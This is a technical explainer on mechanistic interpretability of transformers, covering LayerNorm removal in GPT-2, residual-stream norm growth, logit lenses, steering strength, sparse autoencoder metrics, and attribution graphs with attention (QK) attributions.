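$$\text{loss} \;\le\; \ln V + \max_t\,(z_t - z_y), \qquad z_t - z_y = \frac{r}{\sigma}\cdot(w_t-w_y) + (b_t - b_y)$$

where $r$ is the centred final residual stream, and $w_t$ and $b_t$ are the folded unembedding column and bias for token $t$. The vector $r/\sigma$ always has length $\sqrt{d}$, which is 40 in GPT-2 XL. The difference between two logits can therefore never exceed 40 times the length of $w_t - w_y$, plus a fixed amount. In the LN-free model, $\sigma$ is a constant and $r/\bar\sigma$ can be as long as the residual stream gets. If an unfamiliar token makes the stream 10,000 times longer than usual, a logit difference of 20 becomes 200,000, and so does the loss if the model favours the wrong token.

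The stream can plausibly get that long because the internal LNs are gone too. In an ordinary model, LN rescales each block's input to a standard length, which limits how much the block can add to the stream. Without LN, a longer stream produces larger outputs, which lengthen it further. If the stream grew by 30% in each of the 48 layers, it would end up about 300,000 times longer. Later tokens attend to the damaged position, which would explain why the loss stays high.

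Kanavalau and colleagues identify another source of growth, which they call logit chasing. Once the correct token has the highest logit, the model can lower its training loss further by multiplying all the logits by a number above 1. Without a final LN to prevent it, the model can do this by lengthening the residual stream, so each correct prediction pushes the stream to become longer. Kanavalau and colleagues counter this by adding a loss that keeps the final scale near a fixed target. The auxiliary loss of Baroni and colleagues only penalizes differences in scale between positions, so it would allow all the scales to grow together.

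This difference may be why the gradual procedure gave GPT-2 XL a loss of 2.65 on the same text instead of 130. With so few sequences involved, the lower loss could also be luck. Keeping the final LN and removing only the others lowered XL's loss to 2.53, as expected from the bound, but raised Large's (2.79 instead of 2.65). Even at 2.65, removal raised GPT-2 XL's loss ten times as much on the unfiltered Pile as on the filtered one. Researchers who use these models should probably keep to text that resembles OpenWebText.

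### Exact direct effects, but no better gradients

Direct logit attribution is exact in an LN-free model. Let $W'$ be the folded unembedding and $c$ a component's output. Because the scale is the same with and without the component,

$$\text{DE}(c) = \frac{r\,W'}{\bar\sigma} - \frac{(r-c)\,W'}{\bar\sigma} = \frac{c\,W'}{\bar\sigma} = \text{DLA}(c)$$

and the error of about 50% in the original GPT-2 Small falls to zero. One set of numbers now adds up to the logit (apart from the bias) and also gives the effect of taking each component out of the final stream.

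This follows from algebra, so it holds for any model whose final LN is a fixed linear map, but only for direct effects. If a head also changes what later heads and MLPs do, the analyst still has to measure those indirect effects by patching.

Removing LN was also expected to improve attribution patching, since Nanda had blamed LN for the method's poor estimates on whole residual streams. Baroni and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small with 480 prompts for the indirect object task. They patched the residual stream before each layer in the original model, a fine-tuned control and the LN-free model, and compared the estimates with the results of activation patching.

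The results were very similar in all three. For each layer, Baroni and colleagues summed the absolute errors over all token positions and subtracted the LN-free model's total from the control's, so a positive number would mean that removing LN had helped. The average over layers was −0.026, with a standard deviation of 0.082, so there was no consistent change in either direction.

They conclude that other nonlinear steps, such as the softmax and the MLPs, must be the main limitation. That agrees with the success of RelP, which changes how gradients pass through those steps. Another possible explanation is that removing LN eliminates one error but enlarges others, because LN also keeps the inputs to attention and MLPs at a standard size. Without LN, doubling the residual stream doubles both queries and keys, which quadruples the attention scores (leaving biases aside). In the original model,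 the scores would stay the same. The experiment compares only the total errors, so it can't separate these two explanations. It does make it less likely that the extra training itself spoiled the estimates, because the control did no worse than the original.

The test also left out the residual stream after the last layer, where removing LN is certain to help. Only the final LN and the unembedding remain after that point, so in an LN-free model a logit difference is a linear function of the stream and attribution patching is exact. The last location tested was one layer earlier, before the final attention layer and MLP. Nanda was therefore right about LN at the very end of the model, but this matters little in practice because activation patching there already takes little compute.

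### Lost calibration

LN-free models are often too confident. In GPT-2 Medium, average prediction entropy fell from 2.86 in the original model to 2.53 without LN. The expected calibration error, which is the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy, rose from about 0.019 to 0.034. (An early version of the paper gives the first number as 0.0019, but its confidence interval is 0.018 to 0.020, so the extra zero is presumably a typo.) The extra training may partly explain these changes, since the comparison is with the original model and not with a control.

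Removing LN would be expected to affect confidence neurons, because they work by changing the scale of the final LN. Baroni and colleagues tested the three strongest in GPT-2 Medium, which were the same three in the original, the control and the LN-free model. They replaced the neurons' activations with their averages on 1,000 sequences. In the original, this lowered the entropy by more than 3% but changed the loss by only 0.1%. In the LN-free model, neither entropy nor loss changed. The neurons still have large weights and write to the residual stream, but their output no longer affects the predictions.

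This supports what the earlier frozen-scale experiments found about how the neurons work, but it doesn't fully explain the overconfidence. Removing LN lowered GPT-2 Medium's entropy by nearly 12%, about four times as much as disabling these three neurons in the original model did. Other confidence neurons could account for some of the rest. Baroni and colleagues suggest that attention layers and MLPs may also handle uncertainty less well when the size of their inputs varies more.

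In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three neurons in the control brought its entropy to the same level as the LN-free model's, about 2.785, but the losses still differed by 0.06. Baroni and colleagues take this as evidence that the overconfidence has further causes. It seems to be better evidence that the loss gap has further causes, since in this smallest model the disabled neurons could explain most of the extra confidence but not the worse predictions.

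Ordinary fine-tuning, used as a control, also weakened the confidence neurons, and Baroni and colleagues have no good explanation for that. In GPT-2 XL, the control was more confident than the LN-free model, with an entropy of 2.358 compared with 2.381; the original model's entropy was 2.396. Overconfidence is a clear problem in GPT-2 Medium but a small one in XL, where calibration error rose only from 0.022 to 0.025.

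### From the LN-free copy to the original

Baroni and colleagues narrowed their main claim over time. In the first version of the paper, from July 2025, they concluded that LN "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". In a workshop version that September, they wrote that it was not essential at inference for comparable performance in language modelling. Baroni, Khara and colleagues presented the paper at the ICLR 2026 conference as *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, and limited the claim in its abstract to "these models". The reported increase in loss for GPT-2 XL was 0.03 in all three versions.

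The last version is the most defensible, and GPT-2's small size is only one reason. The experiments show that GPT-2 can learn to do without LN. They don't show that the original model makes no use of it, because a function can matter to how a model works and still have little effect on the average loss. The confidence neurons are a clear case in which the original does use LN.

Heimersheim also concludes that researchers who freeze the scale in circuit analysis are probably not missing important behaviour, because GPT-2 adapts so easily to constant scales. This evidence is indirect, because training on hundreds of millions of tokens adjusted every weight in the model, which may have replaced whatever it lost. Heimersheim notes that before this training, GPT-2 doesn't work at all with constant scales. However, removing layer normalization is a harsher change than the usual analysis, which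 freezes each scale at the value recorded for that prompt and so leaves the model's output unchanged.

We don't yet know whether a circuit found in an LN-free copy also exists in the original. Heimersheim hopes that it usually does, because other interpretability techniques have transferred between related models. The patching results on the indirect object task give some support for this, since similar positions and layers mattered in all three versions of GPT-2 Small. But the copies differ from the originals in at least two ways. Their confidence neurons do nothing, and their first tokens no longer have unusually large norms. Findings about which name the model ranks higher therefore seem more likely to hold in the original than findings about its confidence or about heads that attend to the first token.

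Candidate circuits are easier to find in the LN-free model because its direct effects are exact. A researcher can then use activation patching to test the same heads and neurons in the original model, with every LN working normally. If they matter there too, the researcher has a result about the original model and has used the LN-free model only to find the candidate.

Heimersheim also argues that transfer isn't strictly necessary, because a full explanation of any competent language model would be a major achievement, even if the model were an LN-free version of GPT-2 that nobody uses for anything else. Explaining such a model is a reasonable goal for basic research, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know what a deployed model is doing.

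In 2024, Heimersheim knew of two ongoing interpretability projects that used the LN-free GPT-2 Small. Baroni and colleagues have since released LN-free versions of all four GPT-2 sizes, and suggest testing whether methods that search for sparse feature circuits work better on them. That would be a more demanding test than direct logit attribution, because such circuits depend on the connections between layers, where every LN matters.

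The method has hardly been tried on newer models. Baroni and colleagues adapted their code to Pythia but ran out of time. In their ICLR slides, they ask whether removal works beyond GPT-2 XL "(and Pythia)", which may mean that they have since made progress, but the slides include no Pythia results. Kanavalau and colleagues also limited their fine-tuning experiments to GPT-2. Sandwich-norm models like Gemma 2 would also need more removals, because they have twice as many norms around their blocks as GPT-2.

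## Growth of the residual stream from layer to layer

In a pre-norm model, the residual stream can grow without disrupting the blocks, because LN rescales the vector to a standard length before each block reads it. In most models it does grow, often severalfold between the early layers and the last. An early contribution therefore makes up a shrinking share of what later components read, even if nothing removes it.

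### Why the stream grows

If a block adds an output $f$ to a stream $x$, the new squared length is

$$|x+f|^2 = |x|^2 + 2\,x\cdot f + |f|^2$$

Adding a layer's output $f$ to the stream $x$ makes the stream longer unless $f$ points against $x$ strongly enough for $2x \cdot f$ to cancel $\|f\|^2$. Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Depth with Norm-Agnostic Residual Networks*, point out that even an output at right angles to the stream lengthens it, and that many outputs point partly along it, especially early in training. If $L$ layers each add an independent vector of length 1, the stream's length is about $\sqrt{L}$. According to *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025), the next layer would then have to write a vector of about that length to overwrite what is there.

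In trained models, the norm of the residual stream often grows exponentially with depth. In GPT-2 XL, it grows by about 4.5% per layer on average from layer 5 to layer 41, excluding the first token position, which doubles it about every 16 layers. *Angular Steering* (2025) also reports exponential growth in every model it tested, at rates that differ even within a model family. There are exceptions, including some models from the research group EleutherAI in which the norm shrinks over part of the depth.

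For the residual stream to grow exponentially, later blocks must write larger vectors, although LN gives every block inputs of the same length. Larger weights seem to explain part of this. In GPT-2 XL, the OV matrices grow with depth at about the same rate as the attention outputs. When the MLPs receive random vectors of a standard length, their outputs also grow at the observed rate between layers 30 and 43. But no single MLP weight matrix grows this way, and random vectors produce much larger outputs than real ones, so larger weights don't fully explain the growth.

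One proposed reason for the growth is that a model can overshadow old information more easily than it can erase it. To erase a vector $v$, a block has to write $-v$, but it reads $v/\sigma$ and has no direct access to the scale $\sigma$. If its weights are set for a typical scale of 100 and the scale at some token is 125, it cancels only 80% of $v$. Writing new information with a larger vector avoids the problem. Positions that hold padding or the opening end-of-text token fit this explanation. The stream at these positions is nearly the same every time, so the model could learn its scale there, and the stream's length does fall over part of the depth.

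Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, compared the direction of each layer's output with that of the residual stream in Llama 3.1 70B. Through much of the first half of the model, the outputs pointed partly against the stream, which suggests that these layers were removing information. This changed abruptly around the middle, and later layers mostly strengthened what was already there.

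Weight decay works against the growth, but developers often exempt LN's learned weights $\gamma$ from it, so the model can use them to enlarge a block's output without a decay penalty. Srivastava and Kanan found that $\gamma$ grows with depth in LLaMA-2 7B, with about 99% of its entries following the same upward trend. The weights also vary systematically with depth in the other open models they examined.

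### How early contributions fade

Suppose a component writes a vector of length 10 at layer 5 of a model whose stream has length 100 there and grows by 4.5% per layer:

| Layers later | Length of the stream | Share of the original vector | Length a new vector needs for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| 12 | 170 | 5.9% | 17 |
| 24 | 288 | 3.5% | 29 |
| 36 | 488 | 2.1% | 49 |

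The share is the vector's length divided by the stream's length. The original vector is still in the stream at full length, but the LN at layer 41 shrinks it almost five times as much as the LN at layer 5. A later head can still read the vector if the head's weights respond strongly to that direction.

One experiment roughly measured how far back layers in GPT-2 XL read by restricting each layer to a window of the most recent layers' outputs. The loss was nearly 9 with the shortest window and fell towards the normal 3.14 as the window grew, most sharply between 10 and 25 layers. This suggests that older outputs matter less on average, but the test overstates how much their influence declines, because a 25-layer window removes nothing from the inputs of the first 25 layers.

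Growth also makes the raw length of a layer's output a poor way to compare layers. In the example, an output of length 30 at layer 41 changes the direction of the stream less than an output of length 10 at layer 5. Csordás and colleagues therefore divide the length of each layer's output by the length of the stream it is added to. In Llama 3.1 70B, this ratio was fairly steady in the first half of the model, dropped sharply around the middle, and rose again in the last few layers. They measured it on only ten maths problems, but found similar patterns in other Llama and Qwen models.

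Direct logit attribution doesn't need this correction, because it uses the same final scale for early and late heads. Normalizing each contribution separately would make weak and strong contributions equally long, which would hide the difference between them. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) normalizes features individually to study attention, and acknowledges that this is an approximation because the model normalizes the sum of the features.

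### The logit lens

The logit lens is a method for reading a prediction out of an intermediate layer. It takes the stream $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$ and applies the model's final LN and unembedding:

$$\text{LogitLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LN}(h_\ell)\,W_U$$

This is what the model would predict if the remaining layers added nothing. Because LN rescales $h_\ell$, growth in the norm of the residual stream doesn't by itself make the predictions from later layers look more confident.

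The logit lens can make an early prediction look more influential than it is, because it divides $h_\ell$ by the scale of the stream at layer $\ell$, while the model divides the final stream by a scale that may be five times larger. In that case, if the lens shows a logit difference of 10 between two tokens at layer 5, the stream at that layer directly contributes only 2 to the final difference, which later layers can easily outweigh.

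The logit lens also has problems that have little to do with the length of the residual stream vector. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in GPT-Neo-2.7B it systematically favoured some tokens. They measured this bias as the KL divergence (a measure of how much two probability distributions differ) between the lens's average prediction and the model's. It was 4 to 5 bits at most layers, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final predictions of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B. In BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was often the input token at more than half of the layers.

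Belrose and colleagues give two main reasons. Later layers add vectors whose average isn't zero, so leaving them out shifts the prediction. The directions that represent information also drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a learned matrix and bias for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}(h_\ell) = \text{LogitLens}(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)$$

The tuned lens trains $A_\ell$ and $b_\ell$ to match the model's final prediction. On models with up to 20 billion parameters, it was less biased than the logit lens and predicted text better. It can also correct for a layer's typical scale, but not for differences in scale between tokens. If the residual stream at one token has twice its usual norm, the fixed vector $b_\ell$ has half its usual relative weight.

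### Choosing the strength of a steering vector

Researchers can change a model's behaviour, for example to make it more polite, by adding a steering vector to its residual stream. Because the stream grows with depth, a vector of the same length changes its direction less at later layers. In the model from the table, a steering vector of length 20 at right angles to the stream turns it by about 11 degrees at layer 5 but only about 2 degrees at layer 41. A researcher who uses the same length at every layer could wrongly conclude that late layers don't represent politeness.

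Several recent papers therefore express strength relative to the stream. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) uses

$$h' = h + \alpha\,|h|\,\hat v$$

where $\hat v$ is the steering direction scaled to length 1, so $\alpha = 0.2$ always adds a vector one fifth as long as the stream. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) instead divides by the typical length at that layer. The choice matters at the few tokens with extreme values, where the formula above would add an enormous vector. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) recommends relative strengths for comparing models too, because the stream is usually longer in larger models.

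Setting steering strength relative to the stream's length doesn't solve every problem. *Look Before You Steer* (2026) found that steering stopped working at layer 24 of a 2-billion-parameter model, where the stream's length was about 188, compared with about 75 at layer 22. The paper attributes this to a steering force 2.5 times as great. But if the stream was also 2.5 times as long, the force was about the same relative to it. The small number of remaining layers may be a better explanation.

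Adding a steering vector can also lengthen the residual stream. *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition* (2026) found this effect mild except at high steering strengths. Two methods that kept the length constant still performed differently, so length alone doesn't determine how well steering works.

### Comparing sparse autoencoder errors

A sparse autoencoder's squared error grows with the norm of the residual stream. If the norm is 4.9 times as large and the relative error is the same, the squared error is 24 times as large. Researchers usually divide the squared error by the variance of the activations, which gives the fraction of variance unexplained. *FineScope* (2025), for example, trains its autoencoders on this measure to make layers comparable.

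The fraction of variance explained can still be misleading if most of the variance lies in one direction, as often happens when a few tokens have extreme values. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that autoencoders for Qwen-2.5-7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33.0% of the variance outside the dominant direction. Two layers with the same fraction could therefore differ greatly in how much useful content their autoencoders capture.

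Normalizing each token's error separately avoids giving long vectors extra weight, but makes the score sensitive to unusually short ones. *The Geometric Wall* (2026), which compares autoencoders across 68 layers of two models, also measures the angle between each vector and its reconstruction, which doesn't depend on length. The main findings still held with this measure.

Even an accurate measure of reconstruction may not show how well an autoencoder preserves the model's behaviour. *ReSAE* (2026) trained autoencoders on the part of each layer's activations that a linear map could not predict from earlier layers. These autoencoders explained less variance than ordinary ones, but the model's loss rose less when their reconstructions replaced the activations at several layers at once. This rise in loss is a useful second measure for comparisons across layers.

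### Probes on raw and normalized streams

Changes in scale barely affect some methods. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues tested this with structural probes in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance* (2026). These probes are trained to recover a sentence's grammatical tree from the model's activations. The probe multiplies each word's vector by a learned matrix, so that the squared distance between two of the resulting vectors approximates the number of steps between those words in the tree. Its score is the proportion of the tree's links that it recovers.

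Separate probes trained at 26 points in GPT-2 Small reached a best score of 0.7755 on the raw residual stream and 0.7741 on the stream after layer normalization. On average, normalization lowered the score by 0.005, and the gap exceeded 0.015 only at the deepest points, where the stream grows sharply.

Like the weights that follow an LN, the probe can absorb every part of the LN except the division by $\sigma$. Because each point has its own probe, the probe's matrix can also absorb the typical scale at that point, so only differences in scale between words could affect the result. The test therefore provides little evidence about using one probe at several layers, where growth could matter much more.

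### How much late layers change the output

If late layers write vectors that are small relative to the stream, removing those layers should do little damage. In *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2025) removed one layer at a time from Qwen3, LLaMA2 and DeepSeek models and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test. Removing a layer after about the 18th often had little effect. In the last third of LLaMA2-13B, the stream's direction hardly changed from one layer to the next.

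Sun and colleagues attribute this to the pre-norm layout. The derivative of a block's output contains a factor of $1/\sigma$, so as the stream grows, the derivative of the whole layer approaches the identity. In BERT-Large, a post-norm model, removing late layers did more damage than removing early ones. BERT differs from the other models in many ways, but the same contrast appeared between two 130-million-parameter models that differed only in where they normalized.

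Late layers still affect the model's predictions. Csordás and colleagues found that skipping a layer in the second half of Llama 3.1 70B had little effect on later layers or on predictions for future tokens, but changed the probabilities for the current token about as much as skipping an earlier layer. Late layers probably refine probabilities, which a multiple-choice test can easily miss. For circuit analysis, the small effect on later layers suggests looking for long chains of components mainly in the first half, though the last few layers are a partial exception.

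Growth of the residual stream may not be the only reason that removing a layer can do little damage. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls roughly in inverse proportion to depth, and suggests that many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. If so, removing one of them would do little damage whatever the norm of the residual stream.

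### Rescaling by depth

To make late layers more useful, Sun and colleagues propose LayerNorm Scaling, which multiplies the output of each LN in layer $\ell$ by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$. Later blocks then read smaller inputs and write smaller outputs. In a 130-million-parameter model, this reduced the variance of the last layer's output from about 175 to 25. It also improved training:

| Model | Measure (lower is better) | Pre-norm | With LayerNorm Scaling |
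|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA, 130M | Perplexity | 26.73 | 25.76 |
| LLaMA, 1B | Perplexity | 17.02 | 15.71 |
| OLMo, 7B | Loss | 2.69 | 2.50 |

(Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss.) The benefit was smaller when the model also used a common scheme that starts some weights at smaller values in deeper models, so Sun and colleagues recommend dropping that scheme.

Later tests disagree about whether LayerNorm Scaling works for the proposed reason. In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) found that it lowered the loss from 2.18 to 2.16 in a model with 360 million parameters but raised it from 1.96 to 1.97 in one with 1.7 billion. According to the tuned lens, it also made the models reach their final accuracy at an earlier layer, which suggests that they used their late layers less.

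A smaller residual stream doesn't guarantee a larger role for late layers. If 32 layers write independent vectors of equal length, the last vector is about 18% as long as the stream it is added to. If the output of layer $\ell$ is instead scaled by $1/\sqrt{\ell}$, the figure falls to about 9%, because the scaling shrinks the late outputs more than it shrinks the stream. Training can change these proportions.

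Srivastava and Kanan did find that LayerNorm Scaling helped at 1.3 billion parameters, after tuning the learning rate for each method. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 50.9% with LayerNorm Scaling and 48.0% with ordinary pre-norm. Their results may differ from those of Kapl and colleagues because of differences in training, such as the amount of text (107 billion tokens compared with 400 billion). In very narrow models, however, LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers.

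Their own method, LayerRoPE, replaces the separate $\gamma$ vectors with shared ones that it scales and rotates according to depth. The trained models scale down each block's input but scale up its output, so the stream's variance is 4 to 100 times larger than in the underlying design. LayerRoPE nevertheless reached 52.6% accuracy at 1.3 billion parameters, and in the narrow models it kept improving almost steadily up to 512 layers. A model can therefore benefit from depth even when its residual stream is large.

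Developers may also want to limit growth for numerical reasons. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that divides the accumulated stream by the square root of the number of outputs added so far, which keeps the stream's length roughly constant. This division shrinks old and new contributions by the same factor, so RMSNorm gives nearly the same result with or without it. An analyst who measured only the stream's length would see no growth in such a model, although early contributions would still become a smaller share of the stream as later ones accumulated.

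## The softmax in attention and at the output

Normalization multiplies every contribution at a token position by the same number. The softmax in an attention head links positions, so a component that writes to one token can change how much the head reads from another token without changing that token's vector.

### Attention scores as sums over pairs

An attention score depends on two vectors, one at the query position, where the head writes its output, and one at the key position, which the head may attend to. The score is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each vector as long as the other stays fixed. With the normalization scale frozen at both positions, each vector is a sum of terms, $x_i = \sum_a u_a$ and $x_j = \sum_b v_b$, and the score is

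$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_{QK}\, x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_h}}\sum_a\sum_b u_a W_{QK}\, v_b^{\top}$$

where $d_h$ is the length of the head's query and key vectors. The terms can be the outputs of components or the features active at each position, plus a bias if the head has one.

This split is exact but has many terms. If 100 features are active at each position, one score is a sum of 10,000 terms, and each head computes a separate score for every pair of positions. Most of the terms may be small. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) examined an attention head using crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders that span several layers, and found that few pairs of features interacted strongly. At one pair of positions, a single pair of features far outweighed the rest. But small terms can add up, and *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*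 (2025) leaves open how to describe a score that depends on the balance of many positive and negative interactions.

Some terms in the attention scores have no effect on the attention weights. If a query feature adds 3 to the score of every position, the softmax cancels it, because the weights depend only on the differences between scores. For the same reason, the sign of a raw score means little. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* reports a case where the summed scores were negative at almost every layer, but this doesn't imply low attention weights.

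### Competition between positions

The softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_k e^{s_{ik}}}$$

Suppose a head can attend to three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0, and some component then adds 2 to the second score.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original scores | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Original weights | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
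| New scores | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| New weights | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.04 |
| New weights predicted from the gradient | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.05 |

The weight on position 1 falls from 0.67 to 0.26, although its score does not change. An analyst who split that score into pairs of features would get the same list before and after the weight fell.

The gradient reflects the competition, since the derivative of one weight with respect to another position's score is minus the product of the two weights. In this example the derivative is about −0.16, so the gradient predicts a drop of 0.33 when the other position's score increases by 2. The actual drop is 0.41, because the product rises to 0.22 partway through the increase, when both scores are 2.

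The gradient estimate is much less accurate when one position already has nearly all the weight. With scores of 10, 1 and 0, the first weight is 0.9998, and its derivative with respect to its own score is only about 0.0002. Removing a contribution of 10 from the first score lowers its weight to 0.21, but the gradient estimate is 0.998. This saturation led Kramár and colleagues to recompute the softmax in attribution patching.

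The logarithm of the ratio of two attention weights is still additive. It equals the difference between their scores, so it splits exactly into a sum of terms from pairs of features and doesn't depend on any third position. In the example, it goes from 1 to −1. The head's output still isn't additive, because it depends on the weights themselves.

### Attribution graphs

Most feature-level methods avoid the problem by holding attention patterns fixed. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) did this in *Circuit Tracing* to build attribution graphs for an 18-layer research model and for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. For a given prompt, they make a copy of the model, freeze its attention patterns and normalization scales, and replace its MLPs with transcoder outputs plus error terms. *DifFRACT* later used the same recipe for diffusion models. *Circuit Tracing* uses a cross-layer transcoder, in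 which each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP outputs at that layer and all later ones. The copy matches the original model exactly, but only on the given prompt, because the error terms are specific to that prompt. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) makes this point about the same construction.

Every step in the copy is linear except the threshold that each feature's input must pass before the feature activates. The graph's nodes are the token embeddings, active features, error terms and output logits. An edge's weight is the source feature's activation times a fixed number, which sums the effects of all the routes between the two features through the residual stream and the frozen heads. A feature's input is the sum of the weights of its incoming edges.

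The full graph can have millions of edges, even for a short prompt. Ameisen and colleagues keep only the nodes and edges that most influence the output, which typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten, with a 20% reduction in the behaviour explained.

Error terms limit how far back a graph can be followed, because nothing in the graph explains where they come from. On a disguised request for malware, almost all the nodes at the disguised tokens were errors, so the researchers couldn't trace why the model refused. The replacement score measures this problem, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026) defines it as the fraction of influence from the input tokens to the output that passes through no error nodes. On one of Ameisen and colleagues' prompts, the score was 0.61 with a cross-layer transcoder and 0.37 with a separate transcoder for each layer. *Cross-Layer TopK* raises the score by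 0.04 over a per-layer baseline with the same number of active features.

But a better transcoder doesn't help explain attention patterns. The replacement score treats these patterns as given, so a graph could get a perfect score of 1 without showing why any head attended where it did.

### What frozen attention leaves out

Ameisen and colleagues study the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph has strong edges from "Sally" features at the earlier token to the "Sally" logit. These edges show that heads copied the name, but not that they attended to it because it followed "Aunt". Elhage and colleagues had already explained why heads attend to such a token in their two-layer models, so the newer method explains less on this prompt.

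In another example, the model must choose the year World War II ended from (A) 1776, (B) 1945 and (C) 1865. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options. It leaves out the interesting part, which is how the model determined which option to attend to.

The omission can also hide a token's importance. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the word "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that it acts mainly by changing attention patterns. They chose case studies in which attention was not central, and report that on many other prompts the graphs were "essentially useless".

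The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes the same limitation in the mathematical result behind transcoder attributions generally, not just those from cross-layer transcoders. It adds that the result doesn't bound how much a transcoder's approximation error could distort the attributions.

### Testing whether the copy works like the original

Two models can agree exactly on one prompt and still compute the answer in different ways. Ameisen and colleagues therefore tested the graph's predictions by removing each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measuring how much the downstream features changed. The predicted influence and the measured change had a rank correlation of 0.72.

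Ameisen and colleagues also made the same perturbation in the copy and in the original. One layer later, the resulting changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 and a normalized squared error of about 0.4. The discrepancies then grew from layer to layer, more in the size of the changes than in their direction. The researchers suspect this is because the frozen normalization scales can't correct for changes in the length of the residual stream.

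These results support the graphs as rough guides to what happens within a few layers of a perturbation. But the researchers also froze the original model's attention patterns, both when they compared the two models and when they tested the mechanisms in their case studies, so those tests can't reveal errors caused by ignoring changes in attention.

Freezing attention also makes some of the confirmations weaker evidence for the graph. If a graph has a direct edge from feature A to feature B, suppressing A is almost certain to reduce B, because fixed weights connect them. Only the indirect effects, such as a later change in a feature that B excites, really test the graph. The researchers also often had to set features to negative multiples of their original values, instead of zero, before the output changed much.

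### QK attributions

Four months later, a largely overlapping team at Anthropic added attention to the graphs. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) write the residual stream at each position as a sum of sparse autoencoder features, a bias and an error. They then multiply out the score as described above. The term for two features is the product of their activations and a fixed number, which measures how strongly the head's QK circuit matches one feature's direction with the other's. The bias and error combine with the features in the same way. They list the terms by size and call them QK attributions.

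They also need to know which heads are responsible for each edge in the graph. This is hard when an edge spans many layers. In a model with 12 heads per layer, information can stay in the residual stream or pass through one of the heads at each layer. Over ten layers, that makes $13^{10}$ routes, or about 138 billion, without counting the positions they could pass through.

Kamath and colleagues avoid this by putting autoencoder features at every layer, so each edge spans only one layer and splits into a share for each head. But because they no longer use transcoders, attributions through the MLPs are not linear and may hold only close to the prompt being studied. They tried two alternatives that learn features for the attention layers instead, but these accumulated more error.

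For the "Aunt Sally" prompt, the attributions show the missing steps. At the first "Sally", features for a first name match features for a title at the preceding "Aunt", and a head copies to "Sally" the information that this name follows "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", other heads attend to "Sally" because their queries match names in general and names of aunts and uncles in particular.

To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where certain heads used them to compute attention scores. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for an aunt instead. They had to intervene on 3% to 10% of the model's heads. When they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads, they needed to intervene on fewer than half as many heads, so the other heads normally seem to compensate by attending to "Sally" themselves.

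A head can also use several feature matches at once. In a text with "Aunt Mary Sue" in the first sentence and "Aunt Mary" at the end, the final "Mary" features match a feature on "Sue" for the token after "Mary", and features for an aunt's name match each other. Pairing a feature from one match with a feature from the other contributes little. This suggests two separate reasons to attend to "Sue", which a single importance score for each token would merge.

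On the multiple-choice question, heads attend to tokens with a "correct answer" feature. The query-side bias gives them a general tendency to do this, which strengthens when the context calls for a multiple-choice answer. The researchers suppressed the feature at option B and added it to A or C to check that it controlled the model's choice. They couldn't work out how the model computed the feature, because error terms obscured the inputs from other tokens.

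Freezing attention can hide what determines a model's answer, as in a yes-or-no question about whether a banana is yellow. Changing "yellow" to "red" somewhat altered the features that carried information from the "banana" token. These changes didn't explain the different answer, but the heads that carried the information did. The match between "yellow" and "banana" raised the attention scores of one group of heads and lowered those of another, while "red" had the opposite effect. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads was enough to change the answer from "Yes" to "No".

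Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not attention patterns. In the three-position example, it would correctly break down the first position's score of 2, but that position's weight drops because of the second score. The method computes attributions for every position, so an analyst can look for such effects by hand. But with hundreds of positions and many terms for each, the important ones are easy to miss, and the researchers have no automatic way to find them.

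### Rotary position embeddings

So far, each head has had one fixed matrix $W_{QK}$. This works for GPT-2, which adds information about position to the token embeddings, so position is just another term in the sum. Many newer models, including Pythia, Llama and Gemma 2, instead use rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which rotate each query and key by an amount that depends on its position. The score becomes

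$$s_{ij} = \frac{x_i W_Q\, R_{i-j}\, W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_h}}$$

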